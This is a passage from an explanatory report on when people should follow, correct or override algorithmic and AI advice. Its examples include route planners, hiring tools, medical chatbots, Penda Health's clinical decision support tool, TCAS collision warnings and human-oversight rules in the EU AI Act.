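The two algorithms differ only on type E applicants, whom the predictive algorithm recommends hiring and the complementary one recommends rejecting. Three of the five type E applicants were good, including both engineers. "Hire" is therefore right for three of them, while "Don't hire" is right for two if people always follow it and for four if they override it for the engineers. Someone who followed every recommendation would get 19 of the 25 applicants right with the predictive algorithm and 18 with the complementary one. The participants did better with the complementary algorithm because many of them overrode it.

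This design depends on people having the local information and using it. The engineers were an easy case because the role was on the screen and was enough to show whether the advice applied. If the relevant fact is harder to notice, or if people are afraid to override the algorithm, a recommendation that relies on their correction could do more harm than an ordinary one. Users also need to know that "don't hire" is advice only about applicants who are not engineers.

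Outside the laboratory, designers rarely know what local information people have, so McLaughlin and Spiess propose that designers look at the mistakes people made before they had any advice. If rejecting a good applicant is as bad as hiring a bad one, the algorithm should recommend hiring a type of applicant when at least half of the rejected applicants of that type were good, and recommend against hiring when at least half of the hired ones were bad. Otherwise it should usually make no recommendation. Participants without advice rejected about a third of the type D applicants, all of whom were good, so the algorithm should recommend hiring type D. Of the type A applicants they hired, only 43% were bad, so the algorithm should not recommend against hiring type A, because people who followed that advice might reject more good applicants than bad ones.

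### Advice with conditions attached

An advisor can also name the facts that would reverse its recommendation, as in "take this road unless the ford is under water". The driver then doesn't have to study a list of inputs or work out how much a flood matters. If a neighbor mentions the ford, the driver has an obvious reason to stop and check, even though the remark might otherwise have seemed like small talk.

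Designers can use the odds rule to choose the conditions. If the planner is 90% confident in the valley road and both mistakes are equally bad, only a fact that is more than nine times as common when the valley road is the wrong choice as when it is the right one would reverse the recommendation. Water over the ford would qualify, but light rain would not. Naming a fact is also pointless if the planner already uses it or the driver can't check it until it is too late to turn back.

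Conditional advice misses the exceptions nobody thought of, and exceptions are too varied for a short list to cover. A driver who finds the ford clear may even conclude that the road is safe and pay less attention to a report of a landslide.

The evidence that people use such advice well is indirect. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately across three kinds of task. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the AI to give another answer, are similar. *Show Me How* (2025) tested such explanations with the help of a chatbot. Better-informed users were more cautious than novices who knew little about the faults of language models. The novices seemed to accept the chatbot's answers too readily, although the study did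 not measure this directly. A driver could likewise take "unless the ford is under water" to mean that the planner has accounted for everything else.

### When language models express doubt

Language models can state their doubts in ordinary words, but these statements are often a poor guide to accuracy. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes studies in which models hedged little and inconsistently. In one of these studies, the models' stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of how good their explanations were. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research showing that models answering in English were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. Much of this research tested older models, and newer ones may do better.

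The way an advisor words its uncertainty affects how people respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty had less effect. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. *U-Lens* (2026) notes that when an answer is long, users still have to work out which of the uncertain parts matter for their decision and what to do about them.

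Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed signals would help. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions and GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or colored highlights on the words the model had been least sure of choosing.

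None of the signals made people significantly more accurate. Accuracy was 66% without a signal and between 62% and 65% with one. The highlighted words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, but there was no sign that people got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The scores for each step led people to check less. They searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group that saw only the answers, and clicked on fewer of the links the AI provided.

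People may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. One participant in that group did not verify the answers because the tool seemed to summarize all the key information. The scores may also have been too optimistic, and the questions were hard even for people who searched carefully. By contrast, the calibrated uncertainty figures in the study by Marusich and colleagues did improve decisions. This suggests that the quality of the figures matters at least as much as how finely the advisor divides them.

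Word highlights are also weak when the model lacks a fact. They show how much more probability the model assigned to a word than to the alternatives, given the information it had. A model with no flood data can therefore assign the word "valley" a probability close to 100% on the morning of a flood.

### Warnings that people ignore

The evidence mostly supports the view that people ignore general warnings and that adding more of them will achieve little. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general reminders that AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

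Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one such warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that favored the other diagnosis. They switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. But they gave the advice very little weight even without the warning, so it had little reliance to reduce. The result is weaker evidence about people who usually accept what a chatbot tells them.

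A warning that appears on every recommendation, like the standard reminder on navigation devices, has a likelihood ratio of 1. It doesn't help users tell good recommendations from bad ones, so even a sensible user would learn to ignore it.

A warning that appears only sometimes can be informative, but if most of the warnings are false, people may stop responding to the real ones too, which is known as alarm fatigue. The table covers the same 1,000 recommendations as before, of which 100 were wrong. In this example, the 20 unseen facts were floods that the planner missed because its sensor had failed.

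| Warning | Times shown | Advice wrong when shown | Floods caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This planner can make mistakes", on every route | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 20 of 20, but not singled out |
| Alarm whenever any input is late | 67 | 22 (33%) | 18 of 20 |
| Alarm only when the flood sensor is silent after heavy rain | 15 | 12 (80%) | 12 of 20 |

If overriding right advice is as bad as following wrong advice, the narrow alarm justifies an override on its own, because the advice is wrong 80% of the time when that alarm sounds. The broad alarm catches more floods, but the advice is right two times out of three when it sounds, so a driver who overrode the advice every time would lose more than they gained. The broad alarm could still justify a quick check. Where a missed flood can kill, the extra false alarms may be worth accepting, provided that drivers keep responding when the alarm sounds.

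They are more likely to do so if they can see from each alarm what to check. Blanchard and colleagues found that people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when it cited sources, which make answers easier to verify, but that explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A driver can do more with "No reading from the ford since 6:40" than with "This route may be unreliable," which contains nothing to verify. The driver can phone someone who lives beside the ford and, if it is clear, has lost only a minute to the false alarm.

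## Getting the missing facts to the advisor

A driver who learns that the ford on the valley road is flooded knows to avoid that road, but not which of the other roads is best. If the driver overrides the route planner, they have to choose among those roads without its help, even though it still has better information about them. If the driver can report the flood instead, the planner can rule out the valley road and find the fastest of the rest.

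Overriding a route planner protects one car, but reporting the hazard can also protect everyone else who uses the planner. The report only helps if somebody acts on it, however. A Hickory resident had told Google about the collapsed bridge two years before Philip Paxson drove off it. Accepting every report would also be risky, because a false one could send thousands of drivers down a country lane.

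### Correcting the answer, reporting the fact or sizing the adjustment

Suppose an AI forecasts that a shop will make 200 sales on Saturday and 120 on Tuesday, but the manager knows that roadworks will close the street on both days. During earlier closures, the shop lost 40% of its sales.

The manager could correct the output by typing in a new figure, such as 150 for Saturday. That figure mixes the effect of the closure with the manager's own idea of a normal Saturday, which the AI probably estimates better.

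The manager could instead report the closure and let the AI recalculate. If the AI has learned from earlier closures, it will forecast 120 sales for Saturday and 72 for Tuesday, and the manager doesn't have to estimate anything. This works only if the software has somewhere to enter a closure and enough past closures to learn from. It also lets people enter false facts to get the answer they want. Cohen and colleagues feared that probation officers would do this if they could no longer override the risk tool.

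The manager could also enter only the size of the adjustment, such as "40% lower", and the software would apply it. The AI then needs no data on closures, but the manager has to judge their effect.

Language models make it much easier to report a fact, because a user can type "the street is closed" without a special field for it. The model may still misjudge how much the closure matters. A manager can check this by asking for the forecast with and without the closure. If the two forecasts differ by only 2%, the model has hardly used the fact, and the manager would do better to supply the adjustment.

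### When to ask only for the adjustment

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking a person for the adjustment instead of a full forecast when an algorithm will use the answer as an input. A simplified version of the argument shows when the choice matters.

Let $u$ be the true effect of the local fact, $e$ the person's random error in reading the shared information, and $v$ their random error in judging the local fact. The algorithm already knows what the shared information implies, so it can subtract that from a full forecast, which leaves $u+e+v$. If the person supplies only the adjustment, the algorithm receives $u+v$. Either way, it should shrink the noisy number towards zero. If $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the local effect and $n$ the variance of the noise, the best it can do leaves an error variance of

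$$\frac{\sigma_u^2\,n}{\sigma_u^2+n}$$

The table assumes that local effects typically move sales by 10, so an algorithm that ignores them has a typical error of 10.

| Person's error with shared information | Person's error with the local fact | Final error, asking for a full forecast | Final error, asking for the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
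| 10 | 20 | 9.1 | 8.9 |

Asking for the adjustment helps most when people interpret the shared information inconsistently but have a fair idea of their local fact's effect. It makes no difference for someone who interprets the shared information with perfect consistency, and hardly any for someone who can only guess at the local fact's effect. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

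Software can also learn from a person's record how much weight to give their judgment. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, tested a method that trains a model on a weighted mix of human judgment and the model's own predictions. It was more accurate than letting people adjust the model's output, averaging the two forecasts, or using human judgment as an ordinary input. But such a method needs a history of the person's judgments, so it works better for weekly sales forecasts than for a fact that comes up once in a career.

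### Why users leave out the facts that matter

All three arrangements assume that the person knows which fact to pass on. Members of the public who ask a chatbot about their health often don't, as the trial by Bean and colleagues showed. Participants were given scenarios written by doctors, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. They had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a family doctor or go to the hospital. A control group used web searches or their own judgment instead of a chatbot.

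The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the chatbot users made no better decisions than the control group. They chose the right action about 44% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* reports that the users were also worse than the control group at identifying the condition, although the models alone had nearly always named a relevant one.

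The participants left facts out even though they had them in writing. A real patient has no written list, although someone actually in pain may try harder. No one seems to have directly repeated the trial with newer models yet.

Doctors don't expect patients to know what matters, so they ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the one finally accepted.

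Chatbots often give advice before asking questions. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) that they were throwing up and that it was "maybe food poisning". It recommended sips of water and bland food such as toast and rice, listed the signs of an emergency, and only then asked four questions, including one about major medical conditions. In their example, the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely, which suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication. A patient too ill to read to the end may follow the advice about food and never reach the questions.

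The opening message also contained a guess, "food poisoning", which made the problem sound harmless. Hua and colleagues describe an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms. Users therefore do better to report what happened than what they think it means. For example, "I have vomited six times and missed my insulin" gives the model much more information than "I think I ate something bad".

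### How an advisor could choose a question

An advisor can't ask about everything, because people lose patience. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the recommendation. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well chatbots judge medical urgency, gives the example of a user who writes "I feel dizzy." A user who then mentions weakness on one side of the body needs emergency care, while one who has only skipped a meal and quickly felt better may need only brief self-care advice.

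Let $d$ be a possible recommendation, $a$ a possible answer to the question, and $U(d)$ how good the result of the recommendation is. The value of the question is

$$V=\sum_a P(a)\,\max_d E[U(d)\mid a]-\max_d E[U(d)]$$

The first term is the expected result if the advisor hears the answer before choosing, and the second is the expected result if it chooses now. The advisor should ask when $V$ is greater than the loss caused by asking.

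Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot that they are vomiting and suspect food poisoning, and 20 of them are seriously ill. The chatbot can recommend home care or urgent care. A needless trip to urgent care does 1 unit of harm, and leaving a seriously ill person at home does 30. Home care for everyone does $20\times 30=600$ units of harm and urgent care for everyone does 980, so without further information the chatbot should recommend home care. Urgent care is better for any group in which more than 1 in 31 people (about 3.2%) are seriously ill.

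| Question | Worrying answer | People who give it | Seriously ill among them | Total harm after asking | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you take insulin? | Yes | 30 | 12 | 258 | 342 |
| Can you keep water down? | No | 200 | 12 | 428 | 172 |
| Did you eat anything unusual? | No | 500 | 15 | 600 | 0 |

If the chatbot asks about insulin, it sends the 30 people who take it to urgent care. There are then 18 needless trips, and 8 seriously ill people stay at home, so the total harm is $18+8\times 30=258$. The insulin question is the most valuable of the three, even though 97% of people will answer no.

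The answer to the food question wouldn't change the advice here, even though the question sounds more relevant. People who ate nothing unusual have a 3% risk, which is higher than average but still below the 3.2% at which the advice would change. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) mentions several methods that choose questions by information gain, meaning how much the answer should reduce the model's uncertainty. Such a method would assign the food question some value because the answer changes the risk.

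The value of a question also depends on what the advisor already knows. Suppose 20 of the people who can't keep water down take insulin, and 9 of those 20 are seriously ill. Among the other 180, only 3 are seriously ill, or 1.7%. Once the chatbot knows that someone doesn't take insulin, asking about water can't change its advice. People who do take insulin should go to urgent care whether or not they can keep water down, so the chatbot only needs to ask about insulin.

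The wording of the question matters too. If the chatbot asks only about "medical conditions" and half of the insulin users fail to mention their diabetes, the question prevents 171 units of harm instead of 342.

These numbers are invented, and a real chatbot would have to estimate them. The method also can't value a question that the chatbot never considers. This is less of a problem for the route planner, because its designers know it has no flood data. It could ask drivers about the ford after heavy rain and skip the question on dry days, when the answer would almost never change the route.

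### Whether models notice what is missing

In *QuestBench*, Li and colleagues gave models problems with exactly one missing fact and asked them to pick the right question from a list. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, the model has to ask how many she started with to work out how many are left. The models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, chose correctly more than 80% of the time on school mathematics but less than half the time on logic and planning problems. Those scores are now out of date, but a more lasting finding is that a model could often solve the complete problem and still fail to spot what was missing from the incomplete version.

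*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a much harder medical test, in which 32 models were given 20 complex cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to the long-term treatment plan, and the models had to request test results one at a time before committing to an answer. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%.

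The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, where they often didn't request, and so couldn't use, the genetic results that determine treatment. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. That doesn't prove asking more would have raised a given model's score, since a better model may both ask more and reason better.

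*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether models notice a gap in an ordinary conversation. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical chats for grading AI answers, and cut the second half of the user's last message in each. A good reply would ask for the missing details, or at least acknowledge that something was missing. AI models from other companies graded the replies.

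| Model | Confident answers despite the missing information |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% |

The true rates may be higher, because the AI graders were more lenient than doctors. On a sample of 50 replies, the AI graders approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent doctors approved 52% and 70%. However, many of the cuts fell in the middle of a word, and some left a question that the model could still answer. All four models got at least 92% of a set of medical exam questions right when they had the full text, so the problem was not a lack of knowledge.

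A short instruction can make models ask questions before they give advice. Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that start with a vague message and become more worrying, and tried them on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Without an instruction, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 conversations. They never did so when told to begin with the few questions most likely to change the urgency. The alarming message "chest hurt" prompted questions even without the instruction, so the instruction mainly helped when the problem sounded harmless.

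But the instruction didn't ensure that the models asked the right question. In the vomiting case, only one of the three asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. None had done so without the instruction. The test used only four invented patients, so it can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### A tool that reads the clinician's notes

An advisor can also get local information from what people already write down. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. An early version of the tool gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The 2025 version, which used GPT-4o,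 checked the notes automatically each time a clinician finished an important field, such as the diagnosis.

Penda gave the model a summary of clinical guidelines, a description of its clinics, and examples of what should trigger a warning. A green mark meant no concern, and clinicians could choose whether to open a yellow bell. A red warning stayed on the screen until acknowledged by the clinician, who could still keep the original decision. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, triggered a red warning. Early versions also gave red warnings for many smaller gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule. It also stopped the tool from requesting tests that its clinics couldn't do.

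Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, had access to the tool. Korom and colleagues analyzed 39,849 visits and asked independent doctors to review the notes from a sample. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The largest improvement was in history-taking and examination, where errors fell by 32%. Prompting clinicians to collect missing facts may therefore have been one of the tool's most useful functions. But the reviewers saw only the written notes, so some clinicians may have asked the same questions as before and just recorded more of the answers.

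The warnings did little at first. In the first month, clinicians who could see them left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, almost as often as the tool would have raised one for clinicians who couldn't see them. Some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late. Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians to type during the visit and showed them how they compared with their peers. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't.

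Whether patients benefited is less clear. Among those who answered a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

In a later trial of the same tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days and reached a more cautious conclusion. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes and treatment plans.

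Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases. This suggests that clinicians set aside a lot of good advice, although some may have had reasons they didn't record in the notes.

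### Facts that nobody can pass on

Some local information is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't put it into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to name the sign. The nurse can still rate the patient's condition or adjust the advisor's estimate. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose using human judgment in this way to separate cases that look identical to an algorithm. Since nobody else can check the nurse's impression, the software should first learn from past cases how often such impressions were right.

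Other facts are confidential. A manager who knows about an unannounced merger can raise a forecast by 20% without giving the reason, although a colleague may guess it from the number. People tend to be less careful with their own private information. Flashman, in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, notes that patients paste diagnoses, test results and medication lists into commercial chatbots, whose privacy protections may differ from those of a doctor's office. Someone who doesn't want to reveal a pregnancy could ask for advice for both pregnant and non-pregnant people and follow whichever applies.

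A fact that nobody has noticed can't reach the advisor. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. It was a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She says she would have missed it on any other day and credits AI Consult with helping her. But the tool works from typed notes, so somebody had to listen to the baby's chest and recognize the sound.

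There may also be no time to pass a fact on. A driver who comes around a bend and sees water across the road should brake first and report the flood afterward.

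## Rules that allow, require or forbid departing from the advice

A driver who comes upon water across the road doesn't need a rule telling them to brake. But a company with 500 delivery drivers has to decide in advance what they may do when the route planner recommends the valley road and they disagree. It has five main options:

| Rule | What it means for the drivers | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
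| Free discretion | Each driver decides | Drivers who can tell good advice from bad and who want what the company wants |
| Discretion with recorded reasons | Each driver decides and writes down why | Someone who reads the reasons and compares them with what happened |
| Independent judgment first | The driver picks a route before seeing the planner's | Time for a first opinion, and a way to settle disagreements |
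| Mandatory deviation rule | The driver must turn back at certain signs of danger | Signs that drivers can recognize, and a safe alternative |
| Ban on deviation | The driver always follows the planner | Advice that is nearly always better than the driver's, and another way to deal with exceptions |

Letting people override the advice at their own discretion suits work in which useful local facts are common and too varied to list. But many professionals who had this discretion overrode good advice too often.

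Making people record a reason doesn't solve this by itself, because the US federal probation officers cited factors that the risk score already counted. A better form would have people state what they know that the advisor doesn't use, and the software could flag any answer that is already one of the advisor's inputs.

When reasons are recorded, an organization can also judge the reason instead of the person. If 40 officers each override the score five times because of a drug problem, the organization has 200 cases, which would take years to collect for any one officer. If 80 of those overrides were right, the true success rate is probably between 33% and 47%. The organization can then stop accepting that reason, provided that wrongly overriding the score is as bad as wrongly following it.

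### Judging the case before seeing the advice

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple form of the third rule. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Suppose each person is right with probability $p$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. The final answer is then right with probability

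$$pa+p(1-a)p+(1-p)ap$$

In the first term, the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first. In the third, the first person is wrong and the second sides with the AI. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the result is right 86% of the time, and the second person has to decide 35% of cases. A majority vote of three people would be right 84% of the time and take many more hours of work. On six real datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and geopolitical forecasts, the tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the human majority and required 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

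*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall. When people were also shown an explanation with the advice, the tree still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving spotting fake hotel reviews, a task at which people were barely better than chance.

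The difference comes from how each method handles disagreements. The table applies the average rates to 100 cases.

| Disagreements in 100 cases | Right answers when one person sees the advice | Right answers with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 21 in which the AI is right | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| 13 in which the AI is wrong | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| All 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who saw the advice usually stuck to their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. The tiebreaker had no first answer to defend and agreed with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was usually right.

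When the AI was wrong, however, the tree did much worse. The tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of disagreements, while people who had seen the advice rejected it in 80%. On these figures, the tree is the better method only if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. The AI will be right far less often than that when somebody disagrees with it because of a broken-leg fact.

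The tree therefore protects local information at first but may lose it later. A driver who has heard about the flood chooses the hill road without pressure from the planner. But if a dispatcher with the same map as the planner breaks the tie, the valley road will probably win by two votes to one. Berger and colleagues can't tell from their datasets how often this would happen. They combined existing judgments of the same images, videos or descriptions, so the first person seldom had a fact that the second lacked.

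A simple remedy would be for the driver to tell the dispatcher only the fact, "a neighbor says the ford is under water," and not the conclusion. The dispatcher would then still form an independent opinion. If the fact is hard to put into words, the driver should probably keep the final decision.

The tree also loses much of its advantage when the people and the AI make the same mistakes. In Berger and colleagues' calculations, the tree can't beat both the AI alone and a human majority when people's answers closely match each other's and the AI's. For example, a dispatcher who learned the local roads from the planner is likely to repeat its mistakes.

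### Laws that require attention to the individual

Insurers in the US use algorithms to help decide which treatments to pay for. An algorithm might predict that patients with a certain kind of hip fracture need 17 days in a nursing facility, but a patient who lives alone on the third floor may need longer.

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the standard public insurance for older and disabled Americans. The current rules apply to coverage from January 1, 2024, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The plans may use algorithms, but they must consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. The AAMC, which represents US medical schools, quotes government guidance that an algorithm breaks the rules if it bases decisions on a larger data set "instead of the individual patient's medical history." CMS, the federal agency that runs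 Medicare, also told insurers that they can't refuse a hospital admission based on AI alone.

InsuranceNewsNet's *CMS* reports that the hip fracture patient's insurer may use software to help predict the length of stay. But according to Whiteford's *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior Authorizations*, the insurer must reassess the patient before ending the care and explain in detail why the care is no longer necessary or covered. The algorithm also can't change the insurer's published coverage criteria. Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* links the guidance to lawsuits against Medicare Advantage plans.

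California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers state-regulated health insurers. It bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds that the care isn't medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups.

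Both rules require attention to the individual, but neither requires the reviewer to disagree with the algorithm. Their main protections apply to refusals. An insurer can let software approve a scan, but a person must take responsibility for refusing one. This makes sense if wrongly refusing care does more harm than wrongly paying for it.

Checking that the right documents are in the file is much easier than checking that a reviewer has thought about the patient. Regulators can read an insurer's policies and denial letters, and California's regulators can also inspect the software. Centene, a large insurer, tells its Medicare plans to decide case by case from the history, recommendations and notes, and to name the specific criterion in each denial. A reviewer who signs a denial every ten seconds could still produce a file that meets all these requirements.

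### Collision warnings that pilots must obey

Aviation rules come close to banning pilots from overriding one kind of machine advice. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were heading for each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft from their radio signals and issues commands to climb or descend. The two units coordinate, so one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend.

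An air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS issued a command to climb. They kept following the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS's command to descend. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew had a plausible reason to override TCAS, since a controller with a radar screen normally knows more than they do. But this controller didn't know what TCAS had commanded, and he told them to look for the other plane on the wrong side. German investigators also found in their 2004 report that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so it would be unfair to blame the accident simply on disobedience.

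In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS command immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never maneuver opposite to the command.

Pilots should not follow a TCAS command if doing so would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, wind shear or nearby terrain take priority over it. TCAS has no terrain map and no data on how close the aircraft is to stalling. The near-ban on overrides therefore includes rules that require pilots to deviate when they face dangers the system is known to miss, and other instruments trigger most of these deviations.

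Seeing another plane is a less reliable reason to depart from the command. ICAO warns pilots that the plane they see may not be the one that set off the alert. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty similarly mistook one buoy for another.

TCAS commands deserve this obedience partly because they are accurate and there is no time to discuss them. Coordination matters at least as much, because each crew's safety depends on the other following its command. If both crews ignored the system and chose at random whether to climb or descend, they would choose the same direction half the time. A driver who takes the hill road does not make the valley road more dangerous for anyone else, so there would be less reason to obey a route planner that was just as accurate.

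### The power to override and the duty to use it

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. This requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

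Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly gives people the ability to override an AI system and leaves open when they should. A recruiter, for example, may be able to reject an AI's ranking but never do so. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which obliges them to check the match independently but not to disagree with it. The law allows exceptions for some police and border work.

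In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green compares 41 human oversight policies with the evidence on how people use algorithms. Green concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Green also argues that promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the caseworker when something goes wrong. Green proposes that, before introducing an algorithm, agencies show that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and give the public a chance to object.

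One reply is that whether oversight succeeds depends on the conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* says that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. The child-protection teams who discussed what a risk score left out came close to meeting these requirements, and fewer children in the families they assessed were hospitalized with injuries. A probation officer who sees little beyond the score's inputs does not meet them.

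Another reply is that a human reviewer gives people someone to talk to. A patient can tell a reviewer about the stairs to their apartment even if the form has no space for stairs. That is a good reason to have a reviewer who can hear new facts, but it doesn't show that the reviewer will use them well. So neither reply refutes Green's demand for evidence in advance. The randomized trial of a bail score in Wisconsin shows that such evidence is practical to collect, at least for frequent decisions.

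### How a well-informed person can make decisions worse

A person may have useful facts and still make worse decisions than the algorithm because they have different priorities. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an organization that can either act on an algorithm's prediction or hand the case to such a person.

Suppose a child-protection agency assigns 7 units of harm to a missed case of abuse and 3 to a needless investigation. It should then investigate when the probability of abuse is above 30%. A worker who finds investigations burdensome investigates only above 50%. Xu calls the range between the two thresholds the disagreement interval. The algorithm estimates a 60% probability of abuse for each of 100 families, so without further information the agency and the worker would both investigate. The worker then makes a phone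 call about each family and hears reassuring news about half of them and worrying news about the rest.

| How much the call reveals | Probability after reassuring news | Probability after worrying news | Families the worker investigates | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No call, algorithm decides | – | – | 100 | 120 |
| A little | 55% | 65% | 100 | 120 |
| A moderate amount | 45% | 75% | 50 | 195 |
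| A lot | 25% | 95% | 50 | 95 |

Decisions are worst in the third row, although the worker knows more there than in the second. After moderately reassuring news, the worker closes cases that the agency would still have investigated. In the last row, the news is so reassuring that the agency would have closed its cases too.

Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the probabilities after reassuring and worrying news, and $\bar\mu_P$ and $\bar\mu_A$ the thresholds of the organization and the person. Xu proves that handing over the decision is strictly better only if both thresholds lie between the two probabilities:

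$$\mu_0<\{\bar\mu_P,\bar\mu_A\}<\mu_1$$

The person's information must be able to change the decision, and the organization must agree with the person's choice whatever that information turns out to be.

From this, Xu shows that if the two sides have different thresholds and the person's information is imperfect, there are always some predictions for which requiring a human decision is worse than following the algorithm. Giving the person no algorithm can also be better than giving them the most accurate one available, because a moderately low score can make an already reluctant worker dismiss worrying news.

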